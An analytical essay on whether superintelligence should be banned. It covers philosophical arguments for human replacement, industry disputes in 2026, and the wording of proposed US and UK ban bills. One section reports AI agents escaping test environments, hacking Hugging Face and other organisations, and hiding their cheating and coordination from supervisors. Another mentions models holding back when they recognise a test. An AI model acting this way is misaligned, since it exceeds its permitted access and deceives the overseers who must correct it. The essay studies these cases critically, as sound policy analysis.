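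Suppose inspectors find an illegal superintelligence already running. They could stop it and keep a copy, which nobody can do with a human being. If someone restarted it decades later, it might not notice any gap. Stopping it this way is less grave than killing, although a stop that nobody ever means to end is hard to distinguish from death. The inspectors could also appeal to self-defence. Health officials may quarantine an innocent person who carries a deadly infection, but they have to show that the danger is real and release the person when it passes. People who confine a conscious AI would owe it a similar justification, which they don't owe to a system that doesn't exist.

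This is a problem for anyone who wants to build superintelligence and keep it under human control forever. If the system is conscious, its owners would be controlling a mind that may want something else. They could try to make it enjoy serving them, but then they would have chosen its interests to suit their own. A ban would avoid the problem, and so would a reliable way of building systems that aren't conscious.

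### Shiller's case for replacing ourselves

The view that only actual beings can be wronged has a well-known weakness, the non-identity problem. Large decisions about energy or transport affect who meets whom and when people have children, so within a few generations these decisions change who is alive. If people today wreck the climate, those who later suffer will owe their existence to that choice. As long as their lives are worth living, they can't say that a different policy would have been better for them. Nearly everyone still thinks wrecking the climate is wrong, so we seem to have moral reasons to care how well future beings live, whoever they turn out to be.

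*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues for human extinction. Shiller starts from the principle that people shouldn't improve their own lives if doing so makes the lives of future generations worse by a far larger amount, even if the choice affects who those generations are. He argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice.

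The obvious way to accept only the first principle is to say that harming is worse than failing to help. Shiller replies that when a choice determines who will exist, it doesn't raise or lower any particular person's welfare. It brings about one of two groups with different levels of welfare, so a rule against choosing the lower level is also a rule for choosing the higher one. He adds that most policies have some bad effects in the distant future, so hardly anything would be permissible if benefits couldn't outweigh them.

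Shiller then observes that human lives are far from the best possible. Evolution shaped our bodies for survival rather than well-being, and we age, fall ill, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait a natural mind can have, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out our vices. Land, energy and effort are limited, so he concludes that if they could support artificial beings with much better lives, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to those beings.

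His proposal is gentler than that phrase suggests. He rules out forcing it on living people, asks nobody to commit suicide and wouldn't bar anyone from having children. Humanity would dwindle over generations, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether people have a duty to do this, saying only that it would be the "good and decent thing".

Shiller answers three objections. To the objection that hardship gives life depth, Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever amount of hardship is best for them, whereas it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had the right amount. To the objection that medicine could perfect people instead, the reply is that their bodies would still be hard to repair and would still need food and space. The last objection is that human beings add to the world's diversity. Shiller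 replies that artificial beings could vary more, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

The second assumption makes the argument much weaker against a ban today. Shiller supposes that the makers of his beings can choose to make them wise and deeply caring, but Yudkowsky says nobody has that ability. Until somebody does, a person can accept Shiller's whole argument and still support a ban.

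The claim that extinction would do living people little harm is also doubtful. Shiller considers whether the last generation would be lonely, but people care about the distant future in other ways. They plant forests, write histories and save for grandchildren they may never meet, and much of this would lose its point if they knew humanity was ending. Shiller would attribute this loss to attachment, but it would still be a loss to them, and his principle applies only when the loss is comparatively small.

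Shiller's ban on force also limits what his argument could achieve. If most people kept having children, humanity wouldn't dwindle, and the new beings could get the land and energy only if somebody took them from humans. A family doesn't gain the right to move into your house just because they would enjoy it more than you do. Shiller's argument may be a reason for people to make way for better successors one day, but it doesn't entitle any company to make that choice for them.

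### Inevitable successors and worthy ones

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or AI-augmented people is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority governs the world or speaks for all of it, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to regard these successors with pride, as offspring, or with horror.

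The first step of Sutton's argument assumes much of what a ban is meant to change. If states kept a treaty, the world would be acting together on this one matter, so nobody can use the argument to prove that a ban would fail without first assuming that it would. Even if succession were certain, that wouldn't make it good or give anybody a reason to hasten it, just as the certainty of death doesn't give people a reason to die sooner.

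Dan Faggella, a writer and entrepreneur who popularised the term "worthy successor", uses it to mean an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future. A machine would not qualify merely by outcompeting humans. Someone who wants a worthy successor has a strong reason to forbid unworthy ones, because a system that took over first could prevent any better one from replacing it.

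In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Liron Shapira, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at about 50%, says he could accept a future without biological humans if something like digital descendants replaced them. But he complains that people who accept such a replacement tend to end up endorsing whatever conquers everything in the next ten or twenty years, even if it is as worthless as a cancer.

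### Would the successors value anything good?

Shapira's opponent, who writes as Lumpenspace, gives roughly a 30% chance that no biological humans will remain after a generation or two, and that prospect doesn't bother him. He says he mostly values the parts of humanity that we don't share with monkeys. He puts the chance of a universe without value close to zero because he rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. He thinks that the more intelligent creatures are, the more they want to increase their intelligence. He compares an ant, a mouse, a cat and a person, and says the person is the keenest on self-improvement. He argues that a superintelligence wouldn't fill the universe with paperclips because that would be "boring".

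The comparison is weak evidence about machines, because all four animals were produced by natural selection, not trained by developers as an AI is. People also usually seek knowledge as a means to something else, such as health, money or the respect of their friends. A system that wanted paperclips would also have good reason to become more intelligent, because it could then make more of them. Lumpenspace adds that whoever understands the world better will outcompete everyone else, but that only predicts which minds will spread and doesn't show that their aims are good.

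He also says that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would think. That is hard to reconcile with his confidence that it won't have boring goals, because if we know that little, we can't rule out a goal like making paperclips.

His best argument is that an Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, would have found a modern city terrifying, and we are glad that no such creature got to decide our values. Shapira answers by guessing that if you described modern life in full to every human who has ever lived, at least 20% would object to parts of it but conclude that we were doing pretty well. He says values may change as long as they don't break completely with earlier ones. The 20% figure is made up, and approval from one in five people is a weak reason to give up the planet. But a universe that looked horrible to every human would fail both Shapira's test and Carlsmith's.

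### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

Successors might write symphonies and prove theorems without experiencing anything. If so, nobody would enjoy the better lives that justify Shiller's proposal. He argues only briefly that machines could be conscious. He says that engineers can copy more and more of what neurons do, and that if a machine behaved like us because of similar internal processes, we would be under considerable pressure to accept that it had similar experiences. He allows that this is open to debate, and calls it "very reasonable" to hold that we may never know whether we have created an artificial mind.

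On the total view, doubt about whether AIs would be conscious may matter less than one would expect. In the earlier example, the AI future had a value of 80 trillion. With a 1% chance that its minds are conscious, its expected value is still 800 billion, compared with 500 billion for the human future. Choosing the higher expected value would mean giving up humanity's place for a 99% chance of a universe without conscious minds. Many people would take that as a reason to distrust the total view, or at least expected values when the numbers are so large.

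The result also depends on leaving out suffering. If the AI minds have a further 1% chance of being conscious and miserable, with a welfare of −80 each, the possible suffering cancels out the possible happiness and the human future comes out far ahead. Nobody can estimate either probability with any confidence, so the calculation can be made to support almost any conclusion. The calculation does favour waiting if there is a chance of learning more, because people could still create artificial minds once they understood consciousness better, but human extinction would be irreversible.

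### Taking humanity's side

Even if successors would be conscious and good, people might prefer their own kind. Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, defended what he called "human chauvinism" in an October 2026 lecture, according to the Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. Ball argued that humans are justified in keeping control of civilisation because they built it, and that AI systems may join what remains a human conversation.

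The Harvard Salient's reviewer agrees with Ball's conclusion but complains that Ball never says what is valuable about human life, and so can't explain why human rule deserves defending. The complaint is fair if Ball wants to persuade an impartial judge, but partiality doesn't usually need that kind of justification. A mother can put her daughter first without proving that her daughter is better than other children.

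Partiality doesn't excuse harming outsiders. A mother may not steal another child's dinner to feed her own, and racism is wrong largely because of what it does to people who exist. A decision not to create a rival takes nothing from anyone who exists, so the comparison with racism fails here. If somebody proposed replacing a single nation with happier machines, few would accuse that nation of prejudice for refusing. The comparison would hold for people who tortured or enslaved a conscious AI because it wasn't human.

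Someone may also be loyal to the people alive today without caring much about the human species, which includes descendants nobody has met. Unborn humans have no special claim on us if future beings in general have none. If future beings do have such a claim, it isn't obvious why biology should decide which of them to side with, and future AIs would be far more powerful allies. Such a person may side with living people and future AIs against unborn humans, and may want superintelligence soon because it could cure the diseases that would otherwise kill people now alive.

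About 60 million people die every year. Suppose a superintelligence would end all deaths at once, but building it now carries a 10% chance of killing all eight billion of us. The expected loss is 800 million lives, or about 13 years of deaths at the present rate. For people alive today, it would therefore be worth waiting up to about 13 years if that removed the danger. At a risk of 1%, it would be worth waiting only about 16 months. Even someone who doesn't care about future generations could therefore support a temporary ban, depending on the risk, but would want it to end much sooner than someone who holds the total view.

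The position also separates the living from the unborn too sharply. Most living people want their families to continue, and many would count it a great loss if their grandchildren were the last. Anyone who sides with living people has to give those wishes some weight. Powerful AIs would be useful allies only if they helped us in return, and whether they would is again a question of alignment.

### The quarrel of November 2026

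In the autumn of 2026, the companies building AI began to argue publicly about who should run the future. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, complained in a lecture of a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said the consensus exists because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable," not because they agree that this would be good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

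In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer if the price was their say over what happens next. On 22 November, two days after Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Wang of Meta posted his warning against a "handover" of society. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports both remarks.

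Neither man named Anthropic, but three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that such remarks were directed at a common view inside the company. People familiar with its internal discussions said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited a company slide from several years earlier that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and past statements by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often called for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

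Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". People have defended autocracy since ancient times by saying that it makes better or faster decisions, and he thinks the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view on tasks is "mixed". Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

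Some of the evidence against Amodei is weaker in context. His 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will be "ordering humans" around was about scientific laboratories, where an AI might take the professor's place. Mills notes that he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. The blogger Zvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the November post consistent with Amodei's other public statements. None of this contradicts Mills's report about the employees, whose opinions may differ from Amodei's.

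Amodei's distinction is sound for a single task, since a self-driving car doesn't govern its passengers, but it is weaker when AI does many tasks together. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from the lecture and giving only his own views, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories. If human involvement only slows the company down, its owners have a powerful incentive to take their "hands off the wheel". Once every company has done the same, humans have lost control of the economy, even though nobody voted to let AI govern. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same process.

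Anthropic's work illustrates the problem. Amodei wrote that the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one leading model after another entirely on its own, and that people may want limits on the process. But The Straits Times points out that he didn't say where to draw the line. It also cites the company's stock-market filing, in which Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September and that each new version speeds up work on the next.

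Amodei returned the accusation, saying that some rivals repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, which he called "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Altman has changed his tone. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* recalls a 2017 blog post in which he wrote that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with the machines.

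On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a more definite proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) gives the reasoning that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. OpenAI also said that in September it had paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, which partly answers Amodei's charge that his rivals only talk.

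The proposal goes further than the usual argument about misaligned machines and commits OpenAI to something close to the rule against domination. The company wants to keep building smarter AI, so it isn't asking for a ban today. But it said it would choose never to build superintelligence if doing so meant giving up human control of the future, and that every leading AI company should be willing to promise the same.

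Zvi doubts that any of the companies knows how to keep such a promise. He thinks most of their leaders recognise that handing control to AI is deeply unwanted but have no better plan, so they speak vaguely of democracy in the hope that somebody will find one. The alternatives he has seen are all either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligent AI.

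## Can a law define what it forbids?

The promise OpenAI wants from its rivals would let each company decide for itself when building superintelligence meant giving up human control. A criminal law has to be more precise, because engineers have to know beforehand which work could send them to prison, and a court has to be able to decide whether they did it.

The Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's petition of October 2025, has no legal force, but two bills introduced in September 2026 could become law, and courts may then have to apply their wording. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it in Congress on 23 September. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament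 on 8 September. ControlAI, the group Miotti runs, drew up the British bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI published a full draft in advance, titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, but its wording may differ in places from the bill Sobel introduced.

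### The incidents of summer 2026

Both bills followed a summer in which AI companies repeatedly lost control of systems they were testing. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists the cases Sanders's office cited, including the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in late July. OpenAI later acknowledged that its models had got into four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Meta said one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave it internet access.

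Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack to find the answers to an assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked.

Sanders takes these cases as proof that the companies can't control what they build. The cases also make a ban harder to word, because if present systems can already break into computers and deceive their supervisors, a law that forbids those abilities would cover them too.

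### Three definitions

The Statement sets the highest threshold. It concerns systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so it would not cover a machine that beat every mathematician but couldn't run a hospital.

The American bill would make a system illegal if it meets either of two tests. The sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes the first as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The second covers an AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued earlier, on 3 September, used a wider definition. It included systems that only match human performance across "a broad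 range" of domains or tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so.

Even the narrower version is ambiguous, because "human cognitive performance" could mean an average adult's or a leading expert's. Suppose an assessor lists 100 domains and finds that a model does better than the average adult in 80 of them but better than the leading expert in only 30. The model would be illegal under the first reading but legal under the second. The assessor could also change the result by counting mathematics as one domain or as forty. The Statement avoids the first problem by using the phrase "all humans" and most of the second by using "essentially all" tasks, but this sets the threshold so high that a system might become dangerous well before reaching it.

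Under ControlAI's draft, an AI system counts as a superintelligence if it can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) as they do their work. The definition sets no threshold for intelligence, so it would exclude a brilliant program that could only prove theorems but might include a much less intelligent one that could paralyse the police.

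This wording fits Sobel's presentation of superintelligence as a national security threat, but it protects the state rather than the public. The list leaves out companies, workers, Parliament and the courts, so a system could put most of the country out of work without counting as a superintelligence under the draft. The draft also wouldn't cover most of the losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people hand over the economy piece by piece.

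The definition is also hard to test. Researchers can compare a model's diagnoses with those of a hundred doctors, but nobody can run a trial to see whether the model could neutralise the army. An assessor would have to infer that from smaller things the model can do.

The definition also doesn't require the system to act alone. Sobel also argued for an amendment to another piece of British legislation that does. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", so a system would have to be capable of all three. Without the word "autonomously", a hacking tool controlled by people might qualify. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that on 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham,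 said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. The attack made part of the government ineffective for a while, but a prosecutor would still have to show that a system like the one the attackers used could seriously damage national security.

### How the British draft works

The draft also regulates the precursors to superintelligence, because nobody can safely wait for a finished system and then measure it. It divides these precursors into resources, skills and accelerants. Compute is the only resource it names. The home secretary could require large suppliers of compute to record who uses it and for what purpose, as far as they know.

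A precursor skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four.

| Skill | What the system can do independently |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity attack | Gain unauthorised access to computers, networks or digital infrastructure |
| Human manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into actions that foreseeably cause serious harm or endanger public safety, public health or national security |
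| Financial resource acquisition | Obtain or control enough money, credit or business income to acquire staff, services or infrastructure |
| High-risk technology development | Design, make, modify or procure dangerous technologies such as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |

"Independently" means that people play only a nominal part, supply only what the system directs them to, or otherwise have no meaningful control over the important steps. Ministers could add further skills if both Houses of Parliament approved.

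It is an offence to develop a superintelligence, or to facilitate its development, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Facilitating includes work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, defined as an increase that a qualified evaluator would consider meaningful. Having a system with such a skill isn't in itself a crime.

Suppose a company trains its next model to write better software, and the model also becomes much better at breaking into computers. The company didn't intend this, so prosecutors would have to rely on recklessness. The draft would presume a substantial risk because the skill improved. Prosecutors would then have to show that the company failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge wouldn't have. Ignoring precautions that the government prescribed would normally be enough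 to show this.

Those precautions would reach well beyond the four skills. Developers would have to filter training data, avoid rewarding the skills during training, and identify other abilities likely to carry over into them. Repairing a flaw in code takes the same understanding as exploiting it, so a developer may find it difficult to improve one skill without the other. The draft requires that the burden on a developer be proportionate to the risk, and that the government publish its reasoning and review it at least every six months. A strict government could still use these powers to slow nearly all general improvement in AI.

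An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft names one, automated AI research and development, and prohibits it outright. The prohibition applies when the AI determines or materially influences the objectives, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each important stage. A laboratory whose staff approve every experiment in advance would be within the law, but one that let its agents look at the day's results and choose the next experiments overnight would commit an offence. Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, but whether the company would be breaking such a law depends on who decides what research to try.

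A person who commits either offence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further fines for each day the activity continued. The court would also have to order that the models, training data, specialised code and hardware involved be forfeited and, in most cases, destroyed.

Someone accused of intentionally developing a superintelligence couldn't defend themselves by arguing that the work was meant to produce "benefits of any kind", that they had followed a voluntary safety code, or that they were pursuing other research at the same time. These exclusions are severe, but a ban would hardly work without them, since every company now trying to build superintelligence says its work is for people's benefit. The draft is more forgiving to individuals who had no intention of taking part, couldn't reasonably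 have known what they were contributing to, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. It also requires the government to set up a scheme for developers to report accidents without fear of prosecution.

### The American list of warning signs

The American bill also lists precursors. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include hacking and, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports, the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. ControlAI's draft punishes people for improving a dangerous skill, but the American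 bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these characteristics, including for internal use.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate rule would pause work on advanced AI, which a summary of the bill defines as systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need less than 12 days. A major advantage of this threshold is that a company can calculate the number of operations before training begins. But the number is a poor guide to ability, because a better training method produces a more capable system with the same number of operations. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, but the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full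 staff and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter.

Under the bill, individual violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to doing business.

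### Punishing what a system could do

Both bills judge a system by its capabilities, whether or not it has harmed anyone. The libertarian magazine Reason objects to this in the American bill. Raus (2026) makes the same objection in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* and would rather enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft when an AI system breaks them.

Punishing harm after it happens works only if the courts survive the harm. A prosecutor can charge a company whose software has defrauded somebody, and the fine will make the next company more careful, but nobody could prosecute after a system had overthrown the government. Legislators already forbid people to keep nerve gas or build a nuclear bomb, even if they never use it. If superintelligence is comparably dangerous, a ban on building it follows the same pattern.

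Raus's better argument is that there is no agreed technical, scientific or legal test for when a model has become superintelligent. An inspector can weigh enriched uranium and measure its purity, but AI abilities have no comparable unit. A model that breaks into a computer during a test clearly has that ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or it may have recognised the test and held back. ControlAI's draft partly addresses this by letting inspectors run tests that the company is not allowed to observe, record or keep the details of, presumably so that developers can't train a system to pass them.

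The phrase "could lead to" in the American bill means an assessor must estimate both what a system can do and what that ability might one day make possible. Almost any advance in AI could lead to superintelligence in some sense, so engineers must rely almost entirely on the list of six traits to know what is illegal.

### A present model and a harmless superintelligence

A good definition should cover the systems its supporters fear and no others. One way to check is to apply each definition to a leading model of late 2026, and then to an imaginary superintelligence that far surpasses people at everything and whose makers have a sound proof that it will never hurt anyone or resist human decisions.

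| | Leading model of late 2026 | Provably harmless superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Allowed | Forbidden until the public strongly supports it |
| US: exceeds humans in most domains | Depends on which humans and which domains | Forbidden |
| US: able to disempower humanity | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| US: shows a precursor trait | Forbidden if it shows one | Almost certainly forbidden |
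| UK draft: threatens national security | Probably allowed | Depends on what "can" means |
| UK draft: precursor rules | Legal to keep, risky to improve | Hard to build legally |

Today's models don't meet the Statement's definition. They have solved mathematical problems that no specialist had been able to solve, but as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan observe, they do much worse on open-ended tasks. They probably can't disempower humanity either, since people shut down the agents that escaped in the summer. Under the draft, the British government could still restrict such a model by emergency order, for up to six months at a time, if one of its precursor skills posed a material risk to national security.

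The texts differ more over a superintelligence proven harmless. The Statement would eventually let people build one, since a sound proof should produce the scientific consensus it requires, leaving only the question of public support. Under the American bill the proof would make no difference, because both of the bill's tests concern what a system is able to do, such as overthrow the government, even if it never would.

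ControlAI's draft is less clear, because it covers a system that "can" cause serious damage. On one reading, a system proven harmless can't cause damage, so it isn't legally a superintelligence. On the other, "can" refers to the system's capabilities, in the sense that a gentle but very strong man can break a door. The draft attributes the damage to the system's capabilities, which favours the second reading. In practice the question might never come up, because building such a system would probably require improving several precursor skills or letting AI do the research.

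Whether a ban should cover the harmless system depends on the reason for the ban. A rule against killing would allow the system, but a rule against domination would forbid it, and the American test about disempowering humanity matches the rule against domination fairly closely. The American test about exceeding human performance fits neither rule, because it would forbid a system that was better than people at most things even if it ran on one isolated computer and could not overpower anybody.

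### Would the American bill criminalise existing AI?

Reason argues that it would, quoting the sponsors' September release, which says that AI models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both are on the list of forbidden traits. The magazine also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks at roughly twice the pace it had found for March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that people might argue about whether a doubling means that AI "greatly" accelerates research, but points out that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The magazine adds that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

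Other critics had called the bill too broad before its sponsors introduced it. RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026), a hostile article from 6 September, quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus as saying that "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad", though he found parts of the proposal defensible. The sponsors then changed their definition of superintelligence from systems that match people to systems that exceed them. That change narrows the main ban but not the list of precursors, which is the part Reason attacks.

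The sponsors don't seem to have answered the charge directly. Roll Call reported that on the day Casar introduced the bill, he said it wouldn't pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The pause does apply only above the computing threshold, but Reason's complaint is about the ban on precursor traits. The sponsors' release says the new department would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities" and the "destruction" of superintelligence. The different wording suggests that a company could keep a model after removing the forbidden trait. Casar also said in the release that the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as AI developing new AI in place of humans.

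The sponsors mean to outlaw some of what leading models can do now, and Reason is right that the title "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" obscures this by leading readers to expect a law about future machines. Banning existing abilities is most problematic for a trait such as deceiving humans, because many ordinary chatbots can write a convincing lie on request. ControlAI's distinction between having a skill and materially improving it would avoid making every such chatbot illegal immediately. Its test for automated research, whether a person approved each stage, would also be clearer to engineers than the word "automate".

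Casar may be moving towards a narrower bill. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He then said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. A skinny bill would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the existing bill, as Reason points out, mentions only once and doesn't define.

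### What became of the bills

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the American bill little chance of passing while Republicans held both chambers of Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

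The day before the sponsors introduced the bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he also said American government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If officials follow that instruction, the government will refer to every chatbot by almost the same word the bill uses for what it would ban.

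Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and both versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were then still in committee, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). A bill lapses when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

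The elections give only a rough idea of what the public wants. Voters decided on about 45 local measures on data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them, but Landes attributes this mainly to worries about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. The Statement's signatures are also a poor guide, because its signers were self-selected. Anyone who polls the public about a ban also faces the drafters' problem of defining what it would forbid. A person might want to forbid a machine that could overthrow the government but welcome one that outperforms doctors and engineers, and the American bill would ban both.

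In Britain, Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a few minutes in the Commons to argue for a bill. Bills from individual MPs very rarely pass. The government said it wouldn't support this one but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to change his mind and to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians in a wider coalition, but its members have backed only "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", which could fall well short of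 a ban.

The bill's second reading, at which MPs would normally debate its principles, was set for 13 November. MPs probably didn't debate it that day, because five days later Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described an upcoming debate led by Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, as the first the Commons would hold on the subject.

Burnham moved some way towards the campaigners on 30 November without adopting their bill. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and proposed an international agreement based on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails, the first of which is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

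This is a test of control rather than ability. It would allow the provably harmless superintelligence, as long as people could still overrule it, and it would count against the much weaker agents that hacked Hugging Face. It may be demanding. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. A government that took the principle literally would have to stop companies from building such systems until somebody produced that evidence.

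## Would rival states and companies have reason to keep a ban?

The agreement Burnham proposed would bind only the governments that joined it, and many critics of a ban expect the most important ones to stay out or cheat. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the classic argument for this view in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected machines more intelligent than people to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and thought that work on them would continue even if every government was "in deadly fear" of the result. Because each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, a law that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

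Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. He thought competition would defeat measures short of a ban too, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than a machine without them, and people competing with one another would develop the more dangerous kind.

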